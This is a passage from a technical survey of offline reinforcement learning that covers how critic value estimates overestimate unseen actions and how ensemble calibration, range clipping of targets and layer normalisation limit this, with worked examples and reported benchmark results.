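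$$\alpha_i = \big|r_i + \gamma \bar V(s'_i) - \bar V(s_i)\big| .$$

The threshold $\hat q$ is set so that a chosen share of these errors falls below it. Dividing the disagreement $\sigma(s)$ by this threshold gives the rescaled disagreement $u(s) = \sigma(s)/\hat q$. Where $u(s)$ is high, UNIQ lowers IQL's parameter $\tau$, which moves the value estimate from the value of the better recorded actions towards that of the average one.

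The coverage guarantee applies to the TD errors of transitions drawn from the dataset, not to disagreement, and it holds only on average across states. Upadhyay describes $\hat q$ as a global scale factor. Dividing every state's disagreement by the same number cannot change which states look most uncertain, so a state where the critics agree on a wrong value still appears to have low uncertainty. The TD error is also a poor substitute for the true error, since an overestimate that has settled, like the 99 points calculated earlier, produces no TD error.

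UNIQ averaged 85.2 on nine locomotion datasets, compared with published averages of 81.6 for IQL and 92.9 for EDAC. In a single-seed test on hopper-medium-replay, its score fell from 59.3 to 16.1 without the calibration. However, the full method scored 101.6 on that dataset in the main comparison, so its own two scores differ by about as much as the apparent effect of calibration. The threshold took about 300,000 training steps to stabilise.

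Chenreddy and Delage replace the minimum instead. Their method, ERSAC, handles tasks with a few discrete actions and considers the values of all actions together. Suppose one critic rates two actions at 10 and 4, and another rates them at 4 and 10. SAC-N takes the minimum for each action separately and values both at 4. Yet according to either critic, a policy that picks each action half the time is worth 7. ERSAC defines a set of plausible value vectors and takes the worst one for the policy as a whole. If the set is an ellipsoid around the critics' average $\hat\mu$, with their covariance $\hat\Sigma$ and a radius $\Upsilon$, the policy's worst-case value is

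$$\pi^{\top}\hat\mu - \Upsilon\sqrt{\pi^{\top}\hat\Sigma\,\pi},$$

which is a lower confidence bound on the value of the policy. In the example the square root is zero and the bound is 7. A variant replaces the ensemble with an Epinet, a single network that takes a random input and returns a different plausible set of values for each draw.

The advantage was largest with little data. The scores below are averages over datasets from cautious, neutral and risk-seeking policies. LunarLander is a simulated landing task, and RiverSwim is a small test problem in which the agent must swim against a current.

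| Task and data | SAC-N | ERSAC, ellipsoid from an ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, 1,000 transitions | 69 | 97 |
| LunarLander, 10,000 | 93 | 101 |
| LunarLander, 100,000 | 98 | 104 |
| RiverSwim, 10 per state | 47 | 60 |
| RiverSwim, 100 per state | 96 | 98 |

These scores suggest that taking the minimum separately for each action wastes information, but they do not show that the spread matches the error. If the critics share an error, an ellipsoid built from them has the same error. Chenreddy and Delage warn that without regularisation, their training objective can collapse the whole distribution of values to a single point. Early stopping or a fixed prior can prevent this, so the remaining spread depends partly on these choices as well as the data.

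### A test against realised returns

Anyone with a simulator can check the assumption directly, by running the current policy and comparing the return it earns with the critics' estimate.

1. Freeze the critics and the actor.
2. Choose about 200 states, each from a different episode of the dataset. Reset the simulator to each state, take the recorded action, and let the actor continue to the end of the episode.
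3. Reset to the same state and repeat the run with the actor's own choice as the first action.
4. Add up the discounted rewards to get the return $G$. If the policy or the environment is random, average several runs.
5. Record the critics' mean $\bar Q$, their standard deviation $\sigma$, and the error $e = \bar Q - G$.

The return stored in the dataset cannot replace the run in step 2, because it comes from continuing with the old policy. For SAC, $G$ must include the same entropy bonus as the critics' targets. If a time limit cuts a run short, the missing rewards lower $G$, which can look like overestimation. At $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards more than 500 steps away are weighted by less than 1%, so states at least that far from the limit are safe to use.

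The analysis should treat recorded and policy actions separately. If policy actions have both more spread and more error on average, a pooled correlation can look strong even when spread says nothing about which policy actions are wrong. For each group, three numbers are informative:

- The rank correlation between $\sigma$ and $e$. With 200 independent pairs, values between about −0.14 and 0.14 could easily be chance.
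- The share of pairs for which $\bar Q - \beta\sigma$ lies at or below $G$. If the errors were normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, this would be 84% at $\beta = 1$ and 98% at $\beta = 2$.
- The largest overestimates among the quarter of pairs with the lowest spread, where agreement on a wrong value would appear.

The sign of the error $e$ matters when the critics train towards a penalised target. The penalty lowers estimates most where disagreement is high, so high disagreement may go with underestimation. A correlation between disagreement and $|e|$ could then make excessive pessimism look like good calibration.

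The result also depends on which estimate is tested. *RE-SAC* (2026) compares an ensemble with Monte Carlo returns by picking the closest critic for each state. The paper notes that this measures what the ensemble could represent with ideal selection, not calibrated error. A practical test should use the mean and the penalised value, because training uses both.

| Result for policy actions | Likely reading |
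|---|---|
| High spread, large overestimates | Disagreement is informative, and a larger penalty may help |
| Low spread, large overestimates | The critics share an error, and a larger $\beta$ will do little |
| High spread, small errors | Training is unfinished or unstable, and the penalty may exclude good actions |
| Large errors on recorded actions as well | Missing actions are not the only problem, so check the targets and the fit |

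Without a resettable simulator, researchers can still run the frozen actor for a few new episodes to measure returns for its own actions. If the agent cannot act at all, they can use a version of Hou and colleagues' deletion test: remove one region of the dataset, retrain, and check whether disagreement rises there more than after removing the same number of transitions at random. This tests only whether missing data raises disagreement, so critics that share an overestimate can still pass.

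## Clipping value estimates to a possible range

Range clipping forces a value estimate or target into an interval of returns believed to be possible. It can reduce some overestimates that a disagreement penalty misses because the critics agree. For example, if five critics all estimate an action's value at 130 but the highest possible return is 100, the estimate is at least 30 points too high.

Minimum clipping takes the lowest of the critics' estimates, so in this example it leaves the estimate at 130, while range clipping lowers it to the ceiling of 100. If the critics all estimate 95 for an action whose true value is 20, neither method corrects the error. Range clipping needs only one critic, and it never lowers an estimate below the true value if the ceiling is valid.

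### Deriving the interval

If every reward lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ and the episode never ends, summing the discounted rewards gives

$$\frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; Q(s,a) \;\le\; \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

*Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding* (Adamczyk, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2024) proved that clipping does not change the values to which repeated backups converge, provided the clipping interval contains the optimal value of every action. The proof therefore does not cover a ceiling that is too low.

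The formula's bounds can be wrong when episodes can end. Suppose a robot earns between 1 and 2 points per step until it falls. The formula gives [100, 200], but a robot that is about to fall earns only 1 to 2 more points, and a floor of 100 would prevent the critic from estimating a value that low. Adamczyk and colleagues adjust their bounds for this reason. A simple precaution is to widen the interval until it includes 0.

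Two common reward schemes for reaching a goal give different intervals at $\gamma = 0.99$. In the first, the agent receives −1 at each step until it succeeds and 0 on the successful step. An agent that never succeeds has a return of $-1/(1-0.99) = -100$, and one that succeeds on its first step has a return of 0, so the interval is [−100, 0]. In the second, the only reward is 1 on success, which ends the episode, so the interval is [0, 1]. The general formula would give [0, 100], which is a hundred times too wide, because it counts the reward at every step.

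| Steps before the successful one | Value with −1 per step | Value with a single reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −9.6 | 0.90 |
| 100 | −63.4 | 0.37 |
| 400 | −98.2 | 0.02 |

Even clipping to the correct interval allows large errors. Under the first scheme, a critic can overestimate the value of an action 400 steps from the goal by 98 points and stay within the interval.

Subtracting 1 from every reward turns the second scheme into the first, so the limits have to be calculated from the rewards the critic receives, after any such change. Multiplying the rewards by a positive constant multiplies both limits by the same constant. Adding a constant $c$ to each reward shifts both limits by $c/(1-\gamma)$ if the episode never ends. Otherwise the shift depends on the episode's length, and the limits have to be recalculated.

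SAC's return also includes an entropy bonus. For $d$ action dimensions scaled to run from −1 to 1, the average bonus per step is at most $\alpha\, d \ln 2$, the value for a uniformly random policy. With six dimensions, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 0.42 per step, and the discounted bonuses from the next step onwards can total up to about 41. The bonus has no lower limit and becomes increasingly negative as the policy approaches determinism. A range based on rewards alone therefore needs a margin, unless the critic's target leaves the bonus out.

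A time limit changes the range of possible values only if the program treats it as a real ending. With 1 point per step, a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit of 100 steps, the largest possible value is then 63.4. If the program treats the limit as an interruption and still adds the estimated value of the next state, the largest possible value is 100.

### Limits from known or observed rewards

The safest limits come from a known reward function. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), a method for goal-reaching tasks, relabels failed attempts with goals the agent happened to reach. Its rewards are −1 or 0 by design, so it clips the critic's targets to $[-1/(1-\gamma),\, 0]$.

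If the reward range is unknown, a program can estimate it during training. Kubo, Parmas and Ishii (2025) do this in *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization*, whose online method trains on short sequences of steps predicted by a learned model. They take the 1st and 99th percentiles of the predicted rewards, divide both by $1-\gamma$, and smooth the resulting limits with a moving average. They chose percentiles over the extremes because a few outlying rewards would have made the range far too wide. In a preliminary run of a related method on HalfCheetah, they also saw extreme target values after 30,000 and 50,000 steps.

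Setting the ceiling from a percentile of the rewards suits tasks that give a reward at every step, but it can exclude a rare reward. In a maze where only the last of 400 steps earns a point, 99.75% of the rewards are 0, so the 99th percentile and the ceiling are both 0. Kubo and colleagues compute each target by adding five steps of predicted rewards to the clipped estimate, so in such a maze only states within five steps of the goal would gain any value from the reward there.

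### The best return in the dataset

A dataset also contains evidence about attainable returns. Kim and Sycara (2026), in *B3C*, use it to stabilise teams of agents that learn offline. Their critic rates the joint action of the whole team, and the data may lack a particular combination even if they contain each agent's part of it. The actor's objective includes a behaviour-cloning term, and the critic's target is

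$$y = r + \gamma \min\big(Q(s', a'),\, R^*\big), \qquad R^* = M \cdot \max_{\text{episodes}} \sum_t r_t .$$

The ceiling $R^*$ is the return of the best recorded episode times a factor $M$, normally 1. There is no floor.

The clip is meant to let the actor rely more on the critic. Kim and Sycara found that without it, values often diverged when the critic's weight in the actor objective was high, and performance fell when they diverged. Lowering that weight kept training stable but made the team's performance depend on the quality of the data. In most of their tests on a partially observed HalfCheetah, weights above 1 hurt the unclipped version, while the clipped version did as well or better at a weight of 4. Both versions got worse at 8, but the clipped version declined less. In a pursuit task with three, six and nine agents, the unclipped targets diverged faster as the team grew.

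The table shows returns on some of the simulated robots, each controlled by several agents. Both methods use behaviour cloning and the same critic design.

| Dataset | Best recorded return | Without the clip | With the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 3,866 | 1,043 | 5,404 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 2,114 | 4,668 | 4,757 |
| Hopper, medium | 2,777 | 2,880 | 3,243 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 2,801 | 143 | 737 |
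| Hopper, medium-expert | 3,763 | 3,502 | 3,328 |
| Ant, medium-expert | 2,124 | 931 | 2,078 |

The clipped version had the higher mean on 23 of the 30 robot datasets, and none of its seven losses exceeded 6%. The gains were very large where the unclipped version had collapsed and often small elsewhere, as expected from a safeguard against divergence. On the simpler particle tasks, the clip mainly made results more consistent. In one pursuit dataset, the mean rose from 91 to 104, while the standard deviation over five seeds fell from 36 to 12. Kim and Sycara tuned the actor's coefficients separately for each seed on those tasks, so the scores probably overstate what a new run would reach.

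The paper's ablation compared ceilings $M$ of 0.1, 0.25, 1 and 4 with no clipping. The best value was 1 in every environment except a partially observed HalfCheetah with mixed expert and medium data, where a lower ceiling did better. The paper states that every tested $M$ beat the unclipped version, but its main results on that HalfCheetah dataset are about the same with $M = 1$ (1,103) and without clipping (1,106). It is also inconsistent about where the main experiments used a value other than 1. The text names Ant medium-replay, while the list of settings gives 0.1 for Hopper medium-replay.

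### Limits that depend on the state

A single upper limit for the whole task is loose in most states. An agent far from the goal can't earn as much reward as one next to it, but the same limit applies to both.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Imagination-Limited Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give unseen actions a separate ceiling in each state. A learned model first predicts the reward and next state that an unseen action would produce, which gives an "imagined" value $\hat r + \gamma Q(\hat s', a')$. A second model, trained to imitate the dataset's behaviour, then proposes several actions for the same state, and the critic's highest estimate among them is the ceiling. The target for the unseen action is

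$$\min\big(\text{imagined value},\ \max_{m} Q(s, \hat a_m)\big) + \delta,$$

where $\hat a_m$ are the proposed actions and $\delta$ is a small adjustable offset. Recorded actions keep their ordinary target. If the best familiar action in a state has an estimate of 7.9, an unseen action with an imagined value of 11 gets a target of 7.9. The result is only as good as the critic's estimates for familiar actions, and it also holds back an unseen action that really is better.

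Ablations with three seeds support using both parts, though the effect varies by dataset. When Liu and colleagues removed the ceiling, some policies collapsed on hopper-medium, but performance improved on halfcheetah-medium, presumably because the model's predictions were good enough there. When they dropped the imagined value and assigned the ceiling to unseen actions, scores on halfcheetah-medium-expert and walker2d-medium fell and fluctuated. Offsets from −2 to 2 made little difference on four datasets, although a positive offset sometimes made the policy fail on hopper-medium-expert. The full method averaged 76.7 on 12 locomotion datasets, against 72.8 for MCQ, an earlier method that pulls the values of unseen actions towards the highest behaviour value.

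Adamczyk and colleagues derive limits from the critic's own errors. Let $\Delta(s,a)$ be the amount by which one backup would change an estimate, and $V$ the state value that follows from the current estimates. In their setting, which includes an entropy term, the optimal value satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a) \le r(s,a) + \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')] + \frac{\sup \Delta}{1-\gamma}\Big),$$

with a matching lower limit that uses the smallest $\Delta$. In small random mazes these limits led to faster learning than the constant interval. Results with neural networks on simple control tasks were mixed, and the choice of clipping loss mattered.

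The bound is much less useful for a fixed dataset, because $\sup \Delta$ ranges over all state-action pairs and the program can only compute it on recorded ones. Once an overestimate has stopped changing, $\Delta$ is zero on the recorded pairs, so the computed upper bound equals the overestimate and clipping has no effect. Adamczyk and colleagues also found that the values collapsed to wrong ones when they kept the tightest bounds seen so far while those bounds were inexact. An estimated upper bound should therefore be allowed to rise again.

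Reboul and Halconruy (2025), in *Learning Upper–Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL*, learn upper and lower value limits offline and pass them to an online learner. Their analysis covers small problems with a finite list of states, a fixed number of steps $H$ and rewards between 0 and 1, so no value can exceed $H$. From $K$ recorded episodes, they compute an upper limit $U$ for each action by adding a margin for uncertainty at every step, and a lower limit $W$ by subtracting it. The online agent clips its optimistic estimates at $U$ and explores less where $U$ and $W$ are close. If an action's $U$ is below the value of the best action in that state, the agent can soon stop trying it.

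The guarantee holds only if the data reach every state. Reboul and Halconruy explain that with partial coverage, the upper limit for an uncovered action is about $H$, no better than the trivial ceiling. The envelope is therefore least informative about out-of-distribution actions. Even with full coverage, the worst-case theory requires a lot of data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the leading term for the envelope's width is $\sqrt{H^5/(K d)}$, where $d$ is the lowest probability of reaching any state under the recorded behaviour. With $H = 10$, 20 states per step and $K = 6{,}000$, as in one of their experiments, $d$ is at most 1/20, so the term is at least 18, which exceeds the trivial ceiling of 10.

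The method did better in practice than this calculation suggests. The first experiment used problems with ten steps, 30 states and three actions per state. Regret (the reward lost relative to the best policy) fell as $K$ grew and was well below that of UCBVI, a standard algorithm that learns without offline data. A version of UCBVI that added the offline transitions to its counts did better still, but it needs the raw data, which may be confidential. With the envelope, the online learner never needs that data.

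A second experiment tested whether adding the lower limit helped over a million online episodes, with ten seeds. All rewards came at the last step, and the experimenters varied the range of these rewards. If the final rewards lie between 0.9 and 1, so does every optimal value, so knowing both limits narrows the range of possible values from a width of 1 to about 0.1. Using both limits reduced regret more than using the upper limit alone. These results concern exploration in small tabular problems and do not show how well a neural network could learn such envelopes.

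### Where to clip

Clipping the target is safe for training because the target is a fixed number at each update, so no gradient passes through it. B3C and Kubo et al. both clip the next-state estimate inside the target, before adding the reward.

Clipping the critic's output when training the actor removes the gradient wherever that output falls outside the range. Suppose the critic's value for the actor's current action is 11 and the ceiling is 10. Small changes to the action leave the clipped value at 10, so there is no gradient toward a better action. Clipping the critic's prediction inside its own loss causes the same problem. If the critic predicts 15 for a recorded action with a target of 8, clipping the prediction to 10 leaves the loss with no gradient, and the estimate stays at 15. Kubo and colleagues leave the critic unclipped when they train the actor because clipping would remove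 the gradient that brings values back into range.

In an ensemble, the order of clipping and penalizing also matters. Suppose five critics rate an unseen action at 12, 14, 9, 15 and 11. Their mean is 12.2 and their standard deviation is 2.1, so a lower confidence bound with $\beta = 4$ is 3.7. Clipping each estimate at 10 first gives 10, 10, 9, 10 and 10, with a standard deviation of 0.4 and a bound of 8.2. The seen action from the earlier example, with a mean of 7.9 and a standard deviation of 0.24, has a bound of 6.9, so it ranks above the unseen action only if the penalty is applied before the clip. With independent targets, each critic's target needs to be clipped separately, and disagreement between critics can also shrink over the course of training wherever several targets are at the ceiling. A loose ceiling reduces this risk.

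Softer versions of clipping keep a gradient outside the interval. Adamczyk and colleagues tested an extra loss proportional to the distance between the critic's estimate and its clipped target. The earlier *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni, 2023) also describes replacing the target with a weighted average of its original value and the limit it exceeds.

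Another option is to build the interval into the network. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, pass the critic's last output $z$ through a scaled arctangent:

$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\Big(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\Big).$$

Every finite $z$ gives a value strictly inside the interval. Qi and colleagues used this bounded output to train language models on mathematical problems with a reward of 0 or 1. On a set of 1,460 problems that the model could already solve, a critic with a linear output predicted values outside [0, 1] and training became unstable, while the bounded critic trained stably. On about 40,000 problems, removing the bound slowed learning and lowered the score on a separate mathematics test. Their critic rates states, so no actor follows its gradient with respect to an action. They did not compare the smooth output with hard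 clipping.

The smooth output always gives a nonzero gradient to an actor that follows the critic's gradient, but that gradient can become very small. For an interval of [0, 1], the slope falls from 0.32 at $z = 0$ to 0.003 at $z = 10$, where the value is 0.97. The function also preserves order, so an unseen action with the highest $z$ still has the highest value. Layer normalisation in the critic can also limit extreme outputs, but it does not specify an interval.

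### Errors that a ceiling leaves in place

Range clipping stops divergence much more reliably than it corrects the ranking of actions. Suppose the ceiling is 10, the critic rates an unseen action at 11, and the best seen action has an estimate of 7.9. Clipping lowers the 11 to 10, so the unseen action still ranks first, even if its true value is 3. If only the target is clipped, the actor is still trained on the estimate of 11, and the clip only limits the value passed to earlier states. If the critic rates two unseen actions at 11 and 14, clipping sets both to 10, and the target no longer reflects any real difference between them.

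A ceiling taken from poor data may instead hold down estimates that online learning should raise. Kim and Sycara argue that the critic's estimates only guide the policy, so limiting them does not limit the return the policy can earn. Their results on medium HalfCheetah data seem to support this, since their policy earned a return of 4,757 while the best recorded episode had earned 2,114.

That result does not test the objection, however, because the ceiling is an undiscounted sum of rewards, while the critic discounts at 0.99. If an episode has 1,000 steps with equal rewards, its discounted return is about a tenth of its total. The discounted return is then about 211 for the best recorded episode and about 476 for the improved policy. Both are far below the ceiling of 2,114, so clipping would not have lowered the improved policy's true values.

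The ablation also included a fairer test, with $M$ near 0.1, which puts the ceiling close to the discounted return of the best episode. This setting did worse than $M = 1$ in all but one environment, which is consistent with the objection. It still beat the unclipped version in the reported comparison, so a ceiling that is too low can do less harm than no ceiling when values would otherwise diverge.

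A low ceiling makes the critic short-sighted. Suppose one action earns 1 point now and leads to a state worth 300, while another earns 2 points and leads to a state worth 250, so their true values are 298 and 249.5. With a ceiling of 211, the targets become 209.9 and 210.9. Only the immediate rewards still differ, so the critic ranks the worse action higher. In HalfCheetah the immediate reward is mostly for running fast, so a short-sighted agent can still improve. Kim and Sycara's reply is therefore plausible for such tasks, but much weaker for a maze.

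If a maze dataset contains no successes, its best recorded return is 0, and a ceiling set at that return stops the agent from learning fully from its first success online. The final step gets a target of 1, but the step before it gets $0 + 0.99 \times \min(1, 0) = 0$, so the discovery never spreads to earlier states. Kim and Sycara had no online phase, so this could not occur in their work. A ceiling based on known rewards would be 1 from the start and could stay unchanged when the agent begins to act. A ceiling taken from the dataset has to rise as new episodes beat the old record, and even then it holds down estimates for behaviour better than any yet recorded. Cal-QL instead uses recorded returns as a floor, to keep offline pessimism from pushing values too low.

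## Limiting extrapolation inside the critic network

Changing the critic network can make extreme estimates for unseen actions rarer, whereas a ceiling on values corrects such estimates after the critic has produced them. The most common change is layer normalisation, which takes a few lines of code and requires no knowledge of the rewards.

### Straight lines beyond the data

Most critics are networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0, z)$, so it is either off or linear. Suppose an input moves away from the data in a fixed direction, $x + t v$. The sum in a first-layer unit is then

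$$w^{\top}(x + t v) + b = (w^{\top}x + b) + t\,w^{\top}v,$$

and once $t$ is large enough, its sign never changes again. Every first-layer unit now stays on or stays off, so the inputs to the second layer change linearly, and the same argument applies there. Far enough out, the whole network is a linear function of $t$.

A plain ReLU critic tends to extend the trend it learned at the edge of the data to actions beyond it. Suppose the recorded actions lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the action limit is 1, and the estimate rises by 4 points per unit of action at the upper edge. If that trend continues, the critic rates the limiting action 2 points above the edge, with no data to support the difference. Because actions have limits, the estimate stays finite as long as the weights do not change. But training can make the slope steeper, and a plain ReLU network does not limit how steep it becomes.

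### A bound from the last layer

Layer normalisation standardises the $d$ numbers in a hidden layer separately for each input:

$$\hat h = \frac{h - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the entries of $h$, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A learned scale and shift for each entry usually follow. If $h$ grows tenfold, $\hat h$ barely changes, so distant inputs no longer produce ever larger features.

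Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, derived a bound on the critic from this. Let $\psi(s,a)$ be the normalised features in the last hidden layer and $w$ the weights that turn them into an estimate. Then

$$|Q(s,a)| = |w^{\top}\mathrm{relu}(\psi(s,a))| \le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\mathrm{relu}(\psi(s,a))\rVert \le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\psi(s,a)\rVert \le \lVert w\rVert .$$

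The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The second holds because a ReLU only replaces negative entries with zero, and the third assumes that the normalised features have length at most 1. In the formula above, their length is at most $\sqrt d$, so the bound for standard layer normalisation is $\sqrt d\,\lVert w\rVert$. Both bounds hold for every state and action, however far from the data.

The bound can be very loose. With 256 features and output weights of 0.5 each, $\lVert w\rVert$ is 8 and the bound is $16 \times 8 = 128$, which rules out very little in a maze with returns between 0 and 1. Training can also raise the bound, which doubles when the output weights double. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) proves that layer normalisation limits the instability from off-policy data except for a residual term, which a penalty on the squared last-layer weights can cancel.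 In its experiments, normalisation alone stabilised every environment except Baird's counterexample, a small problem built to make TD learning diverge. It therefore recommends the weight penalty only where normalisation fails.

Ball and colleagues illustrated the bound by fitting a two-layer ReLU network to points in a circle of radius 0.5, each labelled with its distance from the centre. Outside the circle, the plain network's predictions kept growing, while those of the normalised network levelled off.

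Ball and colleagues then tested normalisation in RLPD, a method that learns online from the start and draws half of each batch from an offline dataset. SAC trained on such batches could diverge on complex tasks, and normalising the critic prevented this. On sparse-reward versions of three Adroit tasks, removing normalisation from RLPD lowered the average score and made the results vary more between seeds. They then kept only the expert human demonstrations, 22 of the 500 trajectories. RLPD with normalisation still beat the best earlier method, but without it the agent made no progress on any of the tasks. The argument implies a larger effect here, because narrow data leave more of the action space to extrapolation.

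These agents could test their overestimates by acting. When Ball and colleagues drew every batch from the dataset, the results confirmed that RLPD is not an offline method.

### An update that raises its own target

The bound limits how large an estimate can get at given weights, but it does not explain why estimates diverge. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, trace this to a feedback loop they call self-excitation. An update that raises the estimate for one state-action pair also changes the estimates for other pairs, including the pair used to compute its target. If the target rises faster than the estimate, the gap widens and the next update is larger.

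Suppose a recorded state-action pair has an estimate of 10 and a target of 12, with $\gamma = 0.99$. An update raises the estimate to 11, but through generalisation it also raises the estimate for the next state and action by 1.2. The target becomes $12 + 0.99 \times 1.2 = 13.19$, so the gap grows from 2 to 2.19. The settled overestimates calculated earlier had no TD error, but this kind of divergence shows up as a growing critic loss.

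To measure the effect, let $x$ be the recorded pair and $x^*$ the next state with the action the policy takes there. The neural tangent kernel

$$k(x^*, x) = \langle \nabla_\theta Q(x^*),\, \nabla_\theta Q(x)\rangle$$

expresses how strongly an update at $x$ moves the estimate at $x^*$. With a small learning rate $\eta$, the TD error $u$ changes as

$$u_{t+1} = \big(1 + \eta\,[\gamma\,k(x^*,x) - k(x,x)]\big)\,u_t ,$$

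so it grows whenever $\gamma\,k(x^*,x)$ exceeds $k(x,x)$. For a whole dataset the bracket becomes a matrix,

$$A = \gamma\,G(X^*, X) - G(X, X),$$

where $G$ collects the kernel values for all pairs. The Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure (SEEM) is the largest eigenvalue of $A$. If it is positive, some combination of TD errors grows with every update.

Yue and colleagues checked several predictions on D4RL data:

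- Across runs with different discount factors, SEEM was positive in the runs that diverged. Within a run, it rose together with the estimates.
- For a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent, the theory predicts that the inverse of the estimate falls in a straight line. A line fitted to steps 450 to 500 reached zero at step 605, and the network's outputs became undefined at that step.
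- For a three-layer network trained with the optimiser Adam, it predicts that the size of the weights grows linearly and the estimates grow with the cube of the number of steps. Both patterns appeared.

The step-605 result is hard to dismiss as a post hoc fit, but the theory holds only under narrow conditions. It omits the critic's lagging target network and assumes that the policy's actions and the kernel's direction have settled. Yue and colleagues observed this settling but could not explain it. They also say the analysis does not extend to online learning, where new transitions keep changing the kernel.

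Linear extrapolation explains why the link to $x^*$ can be so strong. For a critic with a single weight, $Q = w a$, raising the estimate at $a = 0.5$ by 1 means raising $w$ by 2, which raises the estimate at $a = 1$ by 2. In a wide two-layer ReLU network, Yue and colleagues found that an update at (0.1, 0.2) changed the output at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much as at (0.1, 0.2). Updates elsewhere therefore raise the estimates for extreme actions the most, so the policy moves to those actions and their estimates are then used in the targets. With layer normalisation, an update had its largest effect at the updated point, and the effect faded with distance.

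### What normalisation changed in offline training

On walker2d-medium-expert, Yue and colleagues compared several remedies in TD3, an actor-critic method similar to SAC, which they ran without the lagging target copy. Layer normalisation kept SEEM low and the estimates stable. Weight normalisation reduced divergence less. Critics with weight decay or dropout behaved much like the untreated critic, and the one with batch normalisation began well but then oscillated. Behaviour cloning also lowered SEEM, but tied the actor to the data.

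That drawback is serious in a maze. On antmaze-large-play, they varied the weight of the cloning term in Diffusion-QL, an offline method with a diffusion policy. With a weight of 0.5, the agent improved at first, but then its values diverged and its score fell to zero. With a weight of 10, the score stayed at zero because the recorded paths were too poor to imitate. Adding layer normalisation at the 0.5 weight gave stable values and good scores, and raised the average over the six AntMaze datasets from 29.6 to 80.8. MSG averages 74.4 on these tasks with 4 critics and 83.6 with 64, so layer normalisation brought Diffusion-QL closer to MSG's 64-critic score than to its 4-critic score.

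Normalisation also helped when data were scarce. With 1% of the transitions from nine locomotion datasets, it raised CQL's total score from about 50 to 300. TD3+BC, which adds a behaviour-cloning term to TD3's actor objective, rose from 70 to 228. With the full datasets, normalisation hardly changed the scores. Even 300 points is only 33 per task, so the normalised agents were still weak, and keeping the values finite did not make up for the missing data.

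*AdamO* (Qiao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) extends the stability analysis to Adam, whose running averages of past gradients change how errors propagate. The paper proposes a version of Adam that also nudges the critic's weight matrices towards orthogonality but keeps this correction out of the running averages. On locomotion datasets of 10,000 transitions, this version raised TD3+BC's average score from 29.6 to 66.1. ReBRAC, which already uses layer normalisation, gained less, from 63.8 to 70.8. As in the earlier theory, the stability condition is local and treats the kernel as fixed.

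### Making values fall outside the data

A bounded critic can still give its highest estimate to an action at the edge of the allowed range. Kim, Shin and colleagues (*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, 2025) trained critics only on recorded actions and then searched for the action each critic rated highest. The table gives the average length of these top-rated actions as a share of the maximum.

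| Actions | hopper-medium | pen-cloned | antmaze-ultra-diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded in the dataset | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Rated highest by a plain critic | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Rated highest by a normalised critic | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Normalisation barely changed the location of the maximum. The upward trend at the edge of the data remained, but its height was limited. Kim, Shin and colleagues argue that an offline critic's values should instead level off or decline outside the data, and their method, PARS, makes two changes to TD3+BC to achieve this.

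The first multiplies all rewards by a constant, up to 10,000 in AntMaze, and normalises the critic. A new network's outputs start near zero, and training raises them towards positive targets. This also raises the estimated value of an unseen action, by an amount that depends on how similarly the network represents it and the recorded actions. Larger rewards make the value function steeper, which forces the network to distinguish nearby inputs more finely, so updates inside the data have less effect outside it. The scaling only works with normalisation, because otherwise the network can fit the steeper function by increasing the magnitude of its features.

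They tested this on the circle problem with labels multiplied by up to 100. At a scale of 1, the normalised network's predictions outside the circle were still high compared with those inside, but they fell at larger scales. The true function keeps rising outside the circle, so the larger scale made the network more pessimistic there, not more accurate. This pessimism is useful offline, but it can make the critic undervalue an unseen action that is better.

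The second change penalises actions the agent could never take. It adds to the critic's loss the term

$$\alpha\,\big(Q(s, a_{\text{inf}}) - Q_{\min}\big)^2,$$

where $a_{\text{inf}}$ lies 100 to 2,000 times beyond the action limits and $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest possible value, computed from the lowest reward or estimated from the data. Fixing low values this far out encourages a downward slope from the edge of the data while leaving the allowed actions mostly undisturbed. Penalised actions closer to the limits gave worse results. The weight $\alpha$ worked from 0.001 to 0.1, but on antmaze-medium-diverse the score fell from 92.0 at 0.001 to 40.5 at 1.

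PARS also uses 4 critics on AntMaze and 10 elsewhere. The table compares its average scores with those of the strongest competitor in each group, before and after 300,000 online steps. Off2On is an offline-to-online method with a pessimistic critic ensemble. The fine-tuning averages for Adroit and locomotion cover fewer datasets than the offline averages.

| Tasks | Best competitor, offline | PARS, offline | Best competitor, fine-tuned | PARS, fine-tuned |
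|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 60.6 (MSG and ReBRAC) | 81.6 | 78.4 (RLPD) | 95.2 |
| Adroit | 75.0 (ReBRAC) | 79.9 | 102.5 (RLPD) | 113.2 |
| Locomotion | 76.3 (SAC-N) | 77.3 | 96.4 (Off2On) | 111.6 |

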